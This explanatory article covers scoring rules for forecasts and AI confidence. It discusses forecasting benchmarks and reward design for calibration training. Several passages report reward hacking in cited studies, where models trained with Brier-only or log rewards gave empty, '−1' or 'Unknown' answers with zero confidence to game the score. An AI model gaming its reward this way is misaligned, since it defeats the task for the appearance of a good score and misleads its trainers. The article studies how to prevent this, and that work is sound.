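A model can have a good average score and still contain a serious error. For example, a model might treat a safe set of states as impossible to leave when the real system leaves it with probability 0.001 at each step. The system then has a 63% chance of leaving within 1,000 steps, but the model's expected Brier loss is only 0.000002 higher than that of the true probabilities. That difference is too small for any average score to reveal in time. It would help to raise an alarm whenever the system makes a transition to which the model gave zero probability. However, the alarm can only come after the transition, and it won't catch a model that gives the transition a tiny positive probability.

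The interval also covers only the past, as Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge, so a long record can delay finding a new problem. Suppose the 0.6 coin model is right for 20,000 tosses, and then the coin's true probability drops to 0.35. After another 1,000 tosses, the average expected score has risen only from 0.480 to about 0.485. The interval's half-width is about 0.007, so it will usually still contain 0.480. A monitor started when the coin changed would typically find the mismatch after about 420 tosses. Engineers who expect wear or drift should restart the monitor regularly and divide the permitted failure probability among the restarts.

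The monitor needs the system's exact state at every step. It therefore doesn't work for a robot that estimates its position from a noisy camera, and Henzinger and colleagues leave partial observation to future work. They also have no general method for choosing weights to suit a given property. Even with sensible weights, the monitor doesn't convert its score into the quantity the engineer verified. An interval of 0.53 to 0.63 may show that the model is wrong, but not whether the robot's probability of staying safe, verified as 0.9, is really 0.89 or 0.2.

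Henzinger and colleagues presented the method at the Runtime Verification conference in Graz in September 2025. They suggest extending it to scores that cover several steps at once and scores designed for verification. Runtime Verification 2026's *Program* (2026) lists no talk with alignment monitoring in its title. It does list a talk by Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner on shielding, which blocks unsafe actions before a system takes them, and a tool for monitoring algorithmic fairness.

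## How are AI systems scored as forecasters?

Questions about the future suit AI systems because no model can have memorised the answers, but the evaluator has to wait for the outcomes.

Some evaluators avoid waiting for outcomes by asking about past events and withholding later information. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) asks, for example, whether UK growth in the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, and allows the model to use only information published before 1 July. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that later information can leak into such tests in many ways, such as when a publisher has edited a web page since the date it carries. Several papers claim, based on past questions, that AI matches the best human forecasters, but Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* does not accept those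 results as conclusive.

In *WorldCup Arena*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six models with web search to forecast each of the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kickoff.

### Three live benchmarks

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, issues 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half come from templates applied to data series, such as whether an inflation measure will have risen by a given date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the standard prompts either ask for a probability directly or let the model reason first. Prompts for data questions include the latest value of the series. On the main leaderboard, prompts for market questions include the market's probability from about ten days before the forecast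 is due. Developers can also submit systems that search the web or combine several models. The original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), used the one-term Brier score.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval, which includes a leaderboard of models given the same prompt, tournaments for developers' own bots, and a comparison with professional human forecasters (*FutureEval*, 2026). The shared prompt gives the model the question's background, the rules for resolving it, and a summary of recent news. Before stating a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer.

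Metaculus scores are based on the log score. For yes/no questions, the peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log loss and the average log loss of everyone else who answered. A head-to-head score compares two teams' log losses in the same way. Metaculus counts a higher score as better, so the signs are reversed below. The log score has no upper bound, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Metaculus instead calculates its 95% intervals from the t-distribution, which relies on an approximation.

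Prophet Arena collects events from active prediction markets and asks for forecasts at several times before each event resolves. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), every model receives the same background material for each event, so differences in search skill don't affect the comparison. Prophet Arena reports Brier scores and the returns from betting on the forecasts.

### Allowing for difficulty

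If two models answer different questions, the one with easier questions will tend to have the lower Brier loss. Metaculus and Prophet Arena deal with this by comparing forecasters on the same questions. ForecastBench can't always do so, because some entrants joined years after others, so it estimates the difficulty γ of each question and adjusts the loss:

adjusted loss = (f − y)² − γ + (average γ)

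For market questions on the main leaderboard, γ is the market's Brier loss. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.05 on questions where the market's loss is 0.04, and another has a loss of 0.18 on questions where the market's loss is 0.20. The first model has the better raw score, but the second has the better adjusted score because its loss is 0.02 lower than the market's, while the first model's is 0.01 higher.

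Data questions have no market price, so ForecastBench assumes that each loss is the sum of a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question, and estimates both parts from all entrants' forecasts. It can then compare two forecasters who answered none of the same questions, as long as other entrants link them. The comparison becomes less reliable as the chain of links gets longer.

The adjustment preserves the incentive to be honest, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes, because a forecaster's report has no effect on the market's loss. (On data questions, an entrant's own losses do feed into the estimated difficulty, but one entrant among hundreds barely changes it.)

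In March 2026, ForecastBench began to publish a "Brier Index" instead. The index is 100 × (1 − √average adjusted loss), so higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* and claimed that it was strictly proper. They withdrew the claim after a reader pointed out that it was wrong, because on a single question the index depends only on the absolute error, which is an improper score.

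The mistake has little effect when there are many questions. If N independent questions each have a probability of 0.7, the best report is about 0.7 + 0.2/N when N is large, or 0.7004 for 500 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute says the mistake does not affect the ranking.

A bigger problem is that index values from different dates aren't comparable. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) found that the human forecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they had made no new forecasts. The average difficulty, which the formula adds back, had risen from 0.056 to 0.077.

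### AI systems against skilled people

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the superforecasters still clearly led, with an adjusted loss of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best of these systems came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The corresponding figures for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 14% and 16%.

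The institute calculates these figures by bootstrapping, or resampling the observed results many times to see how much the averages vary. It also keeps new entrants off the main leaderboard for 50 days so that enough questions can resolve.

Cassi's system also became the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Dominus puts the system's average loss at 0.0220 below the market's, with a 95% interval of 0.0055 to 0.0403. The superforecasters' loss was 0.0173 below the market's, with an interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354. If we treat the two estimates as independent, Cassi's lead is 0.0047, give or take 0.024, which is too uncertain to show which is better.

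The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems that keep improving are being compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

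Scores on market questions also depend heavily on the price in the prompt. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own models with and without the price. Converted back to Brier losses, their typical results were about 0.235 without it, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 0.102 with it. Copying the price, which the superforecasters also saw, would have scored about 0.085. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the market's later price on the due date, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

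Metaculus makes a more direct comparison because its bots and professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions in the same season. It combines the forecasts of ten Pros into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots, which it selects by their performance on separate questions. The table shows the bot team's average loss minus the Pro team's, so a positive number means the Pros did better. The figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the latest comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

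| Season | Bot team's extra loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.37 to 4.87 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | roughly −6 to 7 |

The summer interval comes from Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. On a yes/no question, a gap of 1.25 is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.691 when the Pros gave it 0.70. The summer gap is smaller than the spring one, but its interval is wider, so the summer result is weaker evidence that the two teams are equal. Four individual Pros still beat every bot in the summer.

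The report that an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants, is also well supported. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* dates the win to 5 September 2026 and says that AIs also came second and fifth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two AI models took the top two places. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written while the Cup was still running, reported AI systems in five of the top ten places, including first. Its author works with Preseen, a company that enters these competitions, but still calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. Finishing first among hundreds of entrants also depends partly on luck.

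### Can 290 questions separate first from second?

GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 bot tournament. Metaculus reports peer scores, for which higher is better, and gives GreeneiBot2 an average of 18.90 (95% interval 15.18 to 22.61) over 288 questions. Preseen-Atlas came second with 18.25 (13.52 to 22.99) over about 290. Is the gap of 0.64 evidence that the winner forecasts better?

The half-widths are 3.71 and 4.74. If the two bots' scores were independent, the half-width for the gap would be √(3.71² + 4.74²), or about 6.0. But the bots answered nearly the same questions, so they shared much of the chance variation in their scores. The half-width would be 4.3 with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, and 2.1 with a correlation of 0.9. Even with perfect correlation, it would be the difference between the two half-widths, or about 1.0. A gap of 0.64 is smaller than that, so the sample can't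 establish it, whatever the correlation.

At a correlation of 0.9, shrinking the half-width to 0.64 would take about 3,200 questions, or nearly eleven tournaments of this size. Metaculus holds three a year. These calculations also favor the winner, because they don't adjust for its having been picked from 173 bots for its high score.

The same data do support conclusions about larger gaps between bots. Preseen-Atlas finished well ahead of most of the field, and a bot with an average score near zero would have been very unlikely to match it by luck.

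### Questions that share a cause

All the intervals above treat questions as independent evidence, an assumption that can be badly wrong. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, and 40 of them are about oil, freight and petrol prices that all depend on whether a blocked shipping strait reopens. Model A gives each of those 40 events a probability of 0.6, and model B gives each 0.4. The models give the same probabilities for the other 60.

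If the strait reopens, all 40 events happen. A loses 0.16 on each and B loses 0.36, so A's average loss over the 100 questions is 0.08 lower. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.10 for A's lead. This interval is too narrow, because the 40 outcomes all depend on whether the strait reopens and so amount to one observation. B would have the same lead if the strait stayed shut.

A better method is to put the 40 questions into one group and resample whole groups. With 61 groups, about 36% of the resamples leave out the strait and show no gap, so the 95% interval includes zero. A shared cause is a problem only if it makes the score differences correlated, so it does no harm when both models give the same forecasts.

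The benchmarks contain many groups of related questions. Prophet Arena's 1,367 events include 72,136 markets, or about 53 per event, and the markets within an event often concern rival answers to one question. *WorldCup Arena* has seven predictions for each of 104 matches, or 728 in total. ForecastBench includes up to eight forecasts on the same data question, each for a different date. Its superforecasters answered all their questions in July 2024, so some of the 57 resolved market questions probably depended on the same political events. Dominus resampled individual questions, so the intervals for Cassi and the superforecasters may be too narrow.

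Grouping related questions depends on the evaluator's judgement. Seven predictions about one match are easy to group, but a recession can affect questions about elections, share prices and migration that nobody thought to link. Spreading questions over many months and subjects reduces this problem.

### Prizes for finishing first

A proper score may not reward honesty if a forecaster wants to finish first rather than minimise their expected loss. Suppose a tournament has 20 independent events, each with a probability of 0.7, and the entrant with the lowest total Brier loss wins the whole prize. If all 100 entrants honestly forecast 0.7 for every event, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning the prize in a random draw.

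Now suppose one of them says 0.75 instead. Her expected loss per event rises only from 0.210 to 0.2125, and she beats everyone if at least 15 of the events happen, which has a probability of 42%. If the others copy her, someone can say 0.9 and beat them all if at least 17 events happen. This forecaster's expected loss is 0.25, but the 11% chance of winning outright is still far better than sharing a tie. With many entrants, the winner will tend to be someone who exaggerated and got lucky.

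An entrant with a comfortable lead may do better to move towards a rival's forecasts than to exaggerate, so that no single outcome lets the rival catch up. Either way, the forecasts no longer show what the entrants believe.

The Metaculus Cup paid its human entrants in proportion to their points, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove the glory of coming first. Witkowski and colleagues proposed a more complete remedy in 2018. After each event, a lottery awards one point, and whoever collects the most points wins the tournament. With n entrants and a score between 0 and 1, an entrant's chance of getting the point is

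(1 + average loss of the others − own loss)/n

These chances always add up to 1 and are never negative. If two people forecast 0.7 and 0.3 for an event that happens, their Brier losses are 0.09 and 0.49, so the first has a 70% chance of the point and the second has 30%. A lower expected loss always means a better chance of the point, so honest forecasting is the best strategy if the events are independent. The method needs a bounded score, since a large log loss would make a forecaster's chance negative. The lottery also adds luck, so it takes more events to identify the best forecaster.

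### Choosing which questions to answer

If entrants can skip questions, they can improve their average score without forecasting any better. An honest forecaster has an expected one-term Brier loss of 0.25 on an event with a probability of 0.5 and 0.0475 on one with a probability of 0.95. A forecaster who answers equal numbers of both kinds has an expected average loss of about 0.149, but can lower it to 0.0475 by skipping the first kind.

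Adjusting for difficulty removes most of this advantage. But Dominus found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market when the price is near 50% than when it is near 0 or 100%. The difference is 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. An ordinary entrant who could choose questions could therefore still gain an advantage by picking those on which the market was least certain.

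Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores instead of the average. In the spring tournament, a bot called futuresearch had an average high enough for the top five but finished 41st because it had answered only 51 questions. It may have been lucky on those. The sum gives bots a reason to answer any question on which they expect to beat the others. But an unanswered question adds zero, so bots still gain by skipping questions on which they expect to do worse than the others.

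ForecastBench has a stricter remedy. It requires entrants to answer at least 95% of the questions and fills in any missing forecast with 0.5, which receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever the outcome. An honest forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a penalty of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so they can't expect to gain by skipping a question.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Propriety also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect what happens. Suppose an influential forecaster publishes a probability f that a bank will fail, and a higher f makes more depositors withdraw their money, so that the actual probability of failure becomes 0.3 + 0.6f. An honest forecast has to equal the probability of failure after people have read it, and only f = 0.75 does, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75.

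The expected one-term Brier loss is 0.3 − 0.2f², which equals 0.1875 at the honest forecast and 0.10 at f = 1. The forecaster does best by announcing that the bank will certainly fail, because the announcement raises the probability of failure from 75% to 90% and so makes the outcome easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the best report generally doesn't match the forecaster's beliefs. For yes/no events where this influence is limited, they show that a suitable scoring rule can bring the best report as close as desired to an honest one, but they prove that no rule can guarantee this with three or more outcomes.

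The tangent picture of proper scores shows how such a rule can work. If the probability of the event is p(f) when the forecaster reports f, the expected loss is H(f) + H′(f)(p(f) − f), where H is the score's entropy curve. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives

p(f) − f = −p′(f)H′(f)/H″(f)

The left side is the forecast's dishonesty. It is small if the curve's slope is everywhere small compared with its curvature. The curve H(f) = −e^(kf) has this property, since H′/H″ is always 1/k. With k = 60, the forecaster in the bank example does best by reporting 0.775, and the true probability is then 0.765.

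This rule is bounded but hardly practical. Its curvature is about 10²⁶ times greater at f = 1 than at f = 0, so its range is enormous compared with the penalties for most errors. An evaluator could therefore learn almost nothing from a sample of realistic size.

Benchmarks can usually avoid the problem by keeping forecasts secret until the events resolve. They also need to score forecasts against something the forecasters can't easily influence. According to *ForecastBench* (2025), a set of slides on the original system, the benchmark scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's current forecast. An entrant who also traded on a thin market could have improved a provisional score by pushing the price towards their own forecast. Scoring against the outcome instead removes that opportunity, unless the entrant can influence the event.

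## What changes when a model chooses both its answer and its confidence?

In the forecasting benchmarks, someone else writes the question and the model only supplies a probability. When a language model tells a user which year a bridge opened, it chooses both the answer and its confidence in it. The event it is forecasting is "this answer is correct", so it can change the event by giving a different answer.

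When a model chooses both its answer and its confidence, a proper score alone rewards deliberate mistakes. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer with a confidence of 0.6, its expected one-term Brier loss is 0.24. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "banana", with a confidence of 0, its loss is 0. The log and spherical scores have the same flaw, since their entropy is zero for a certain outcome and positive for an uncertain one.

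Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring many of its responses with a reward and making the high-reward responses more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used it to further train a model that answered about 63% of test questions correctly, with the Brier loss as the only penalty. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect.

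### How large must the bonus be?

The obvious repair is to pay a bonus for correct answers. The reward is then the bonus, if the answer is right, minus the loss. With a bonus of 1 and the one-term Brier loss, an answer with probability p of being right and an honest confidence of p has an expected reward of

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This expected reward rises with p, so the model always does best by giving its most likely answer. With the log loss, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5, this equals 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, which is less than the 0 the model would get by deliberately answering wrong.

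| Chance that the answer is right | One-term Brier | Full Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | −0.080 | −0.225 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | −0.125 | −0.312 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | −0.193 |
| 0.80 | 0.640 | 0.480 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the log loss, a deliberate error scores better than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The full Brier loss is twice as large as the one-term form, so with a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, it also favors a deliberate error when the honest answer has less than a 50% chance of being right.

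The general condition follows from the arch picture of proper scores. Let λ be the bonus, and let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the losses for stating confidence q in an answer that proves right or wrong. The expected reward for an honest confidence is λp − H(p), where H is the entropy of the score. It never falls as p rises if λ is at least the slope of H everywhere. That slope is S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), the difference between the tangent's heights at the two edges. Because H is an arch, it is steepest at p = 0, so the condition is

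λ ≥ S(0, 1) − S(0, 0)

The bonus must be at least the extra loss for giving zero confidence to a correct answer. This extra loss is 1 for the one-term Brier and spherical scores, 2 for the full Brier score, and 10 for the power rule with α = 1.1. It is infinite for the log score, so no bonus is large enough.

Damani and colleagues prove this condition in an appendix, where two lines of the printed proof have sign errors that don't affect the result. Their main theorem covers the one-term Brier loss with a bonus of 1. They show that the best confidence for any answer is its true chance of being right, and that among answers with honest confidences, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

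Requiring a bounded score is sufficient but slightly stricter than necessary. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, characterise all the rewards under which a model scores best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its honest confidence. One of them gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the reported confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 1, but honestly reporting the probability p of being right still earns p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average, which rises with p. A reward can therefore punish certainty in a wrong answer without limit, but its penalty for zero confidence in a right answer must be finite.

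### What training with the bonus achieved

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and had it write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure.

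The table compares the resulting model with the untrained model, a model given ordinary training that rewards only correctness, and that same ordinarily trained model paired with a second 7B model trained to judge its answers. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence. The "unfamiliar" columns average results over six other datasets on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

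| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Brier loss | Calibration gap | Unfamiliar accuracy | Brier loss | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, second model judges | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

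The correctness-only model was wrong 37% of the time and had a Brier loss of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty in every answer. RLCR removed nearly all of that overconfidence. The drop of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy is probably too small to establish with 1,000 test questions.

A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.621 would have a Brier loss of 0.235 and no calibration gap. RLCR's loss of 0.21 is only slightly lower. Most of its improvement over ordinary training therefore came from learning how often it was right overall, and a smaller part came from learning which answers were more likely to be wrong.

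On the unfamiliar datasets, ordinary training worsened calibration, while RLCR halved the gap between confidence and accuracy. But RLCR's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. Results on a single dataset can also be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the correctness-only model appeared well calibrated because its confidence is between 85% and 100% on every dataset.

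The mathematics results are less favourable to RLCR. After training on 15,000 problems, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut the Brier loss from 0.28 to 0.17, but the second model did slightly better, at 0.15. A version of RLCR first trained to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty reached 0.14, but its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

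Damani and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from the reward or the written analysis. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration gap on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without the analysis had a gap of 0.09 and used less than half as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as RLCR with it. They repeated the training with two other open models. OLMo-2-7B had a gap of 0.09 after RLCR, compared with 0.38 after ordinary training, and Qwen3-8B had a gap of 0.23, compared with 0.36.

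A model's confidences can also be well calibrated for individual answers but inconsistent with each other. If the model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, and only one can be right, its confidences in them should add up to at most 1. RLCR's sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

### Do models really exploit a log reward?

Damani and colleagues tested this on a small task. The model is shown up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options, and it can either predict the next draw or answer −1, which is never right. With a bonus of 1 for a correct answer and the log loss, the model learned to answer −1 with zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier loss instead, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. But on HotpotQA, a model trained with the log reward didn't learn to give wrong answers with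 zero confidence. Its accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below RLCR's, and its calibration gap was 0.07.

Tan and colleagues found much clearer exploitation in real datasets. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on several datasets and compared its accuracy on easy and hard questions. Every reward in this table includes a bonus of 1:

| Loss subtracted from the bonus | Big-Math, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard |
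|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| One-term Brier | 31.2% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 39.8% |
| Twice the one-term Brier | 31.9% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Log | 27.5% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Log, divided by 5.3 | 31.4% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 42.6% |

The pattern on the modified HotpotQA questions fits the theory. Doubling the Brier loss cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where an honest answer is more likely to fall below the break-even point. The log loss, which has a higher break-even point, reduced accuracy more. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

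It is still unclear why the same flaw ruins training on DeepMath but barely matters on Big-Math. Damani and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on the data and the model's size. A reward with a loophole may work well for one model and fail for another, so a successful run is weak evidence that the reward is safe.

The last row of the table shows that an altered log loss can work. If the evaluator clips confidences to between 1/203 and 202/203, the extra loss for the lowest permitted confidence in a right answer is ln 202, or about 5.3. A correctness bonus of 5.3 is then enough, and dividing both the loss and the bonus by 5.3 brings the bonus back to 1. Without clipping, a deliberate error still scores better than an honest answer with less than about a 1.3% chance of being right, though Tan and colleagues saw no sign that the model used this loophole. They also credit Shuford and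 colleagues' 1966 paper with a truncated log score of this kind and an early version of the correctness bonus.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids the need for a bonus by using a clipped log reward to train a model to state its confidence in an answer it has already given. The model can't improve its score by changing the answer, so it is in the same position as an ordinary forecaster. Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation with the Brier loss, so that the reward affected only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0%, with a calibration gap of 0.08. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also treats the solution and the confidence as separate blocks when training on mathematics.

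### Objections to the Brier reward

A bonus of 1 for a correct answer only just meets the condition for the Brier loss. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that use tools such as web search, objects that the lowest score for a correct answer then equals the highest score for a wrong one. Both occur at zero confidence, where a correct answer scores 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong answer also scores 0.

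The reward gives a model little incentive to improve on hard questions, although this doesn't contradict the theorem. The expected reward is p², so a model that raises its chance of success from 5% to 10% gains only 0.0075, compared with 0.05 under a plain correctness reward. Raising the bonus for a correct answer to 2 makes the expected reward p² + p. The same improvement then earns 0.0575, and honest confidence is still optimal.

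*The Confidence Dichotomy* instead proposes a reward with separate calibration terms for right and wrong answers, which guarantees a gap between the rewards for the two. Unequal weights on those terms can distort the model's stated confidence. If squared error counts twice as much for wrong answers as for right ones, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of 1/3.

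Another objection concerns learning rather than incentives. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns only from the confidences the model states. The training typically generates a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response in a group is wrong and states a confidence of 0.95, they all lose about 0.90, and the comparison doesn't show that a confidence of 0.3 would have lost only 0.09. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes taking the confidence from a separate numerical readout instead of the model's words. Training can then adjust the number by following the slope of the score, without the model first having to try a better value.

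Tan and colleagues' experiments suggest that a reward can create the right incentive and still reduce accuracy. Their reward that sets no limit on the penalty for certainty in a wrong answer meets every theoretical condition, but accuracy on hard DeepMath questions fell from 41.9% to 29.2%. Accuracy on the other datasets stayed close to that of ordinary training.

The choice among valid rewards also affects whether a model errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, a model's expected Brier reward falls by 0.04 if it states either 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5. Under the reward with the unlimited penalty, the expected reward falls by 0.032 for stating 0.3 and by 0.055 for stating 0.7. In most of the experiments, models trained with rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily ended up less overconfident. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath,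 where many responses had an invalid format.

### Making guesses cost something in benchmarks

Most benchmarks reward a correct answer and subtract nothing for a wrong one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models keep stating plausible falsehoods. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, even guessing a random date, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has the higher expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

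Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and state it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty for an error is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75 and 9 when t is 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for 0.75, apparently by mistake.) When t is above 0, a deliberate error is never worthwhile, because "I don't know" carries no penalty.

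School exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues extend this idea by proposing that models be told the penalty and that established benchmarks adopt it. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does may each suit some uses, but no single model can be best for all of them. Stating the penalty in the question lets the same model adapt to each confidence threshold.

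*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, tests a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The test used 4,326 short factual questions and four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer aiming for accuracy would reject it. With the penalty stated in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every threshold. With no penalty, however, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

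Stating the scoring rule in the prompt evidently doesn't make a model follow it well. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt included the penalty. They would have done better by saying "I don't know" every time.

Higher thresholds also make the score less precise. The score's range is 1/(1 − t), which is 10 at a threshold of 0.9. For 4,326 independent questions, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a confidence interval with a half-width of 0.21, compared with 0.021 when there is no penalty.

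### Two proposals, one score

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the RLCR reward is twice the average of Kalai's rescaled scores over all confidence thresholds. Multiplying Kalai's scores at threshold t by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. If a model states a confidence q, the evaluator counts its answer at every threshold up to q and treats it as abstaining at every threshold above q. Averaging the scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 then gives q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these amounts gives the RLCR rewards, 1 − (1 − q)² and −q².

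This is the earlier construction of proper scores from practical decisions, except that the choice is whether to answer instead of whether to go without rain protection. The weights matter here too. Tan and colleagues show that averaging Kalai's original scores over thresholds, without the factor of 1 − t, gives their reward with the unlimited penalty for certainty in a wrong answer. The penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, and the factor of 1 − t keeps the RLCR reward bounded.

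A single threshold t reveals much less than a stated confidence, because it shows only whether the model acts as if its chance of being right is above or below t. Damani and colleagues trained a model with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to Kalai's rule at t = 0.5. When they asked it for numerical confidences, its calibration gap on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times RLCR's. The comparison is a little unfair, because they had not trained that model to state a number. Kalai and colleagues doubt that numerical confidences always suit a conversation, since few users want to hear that a model is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday.

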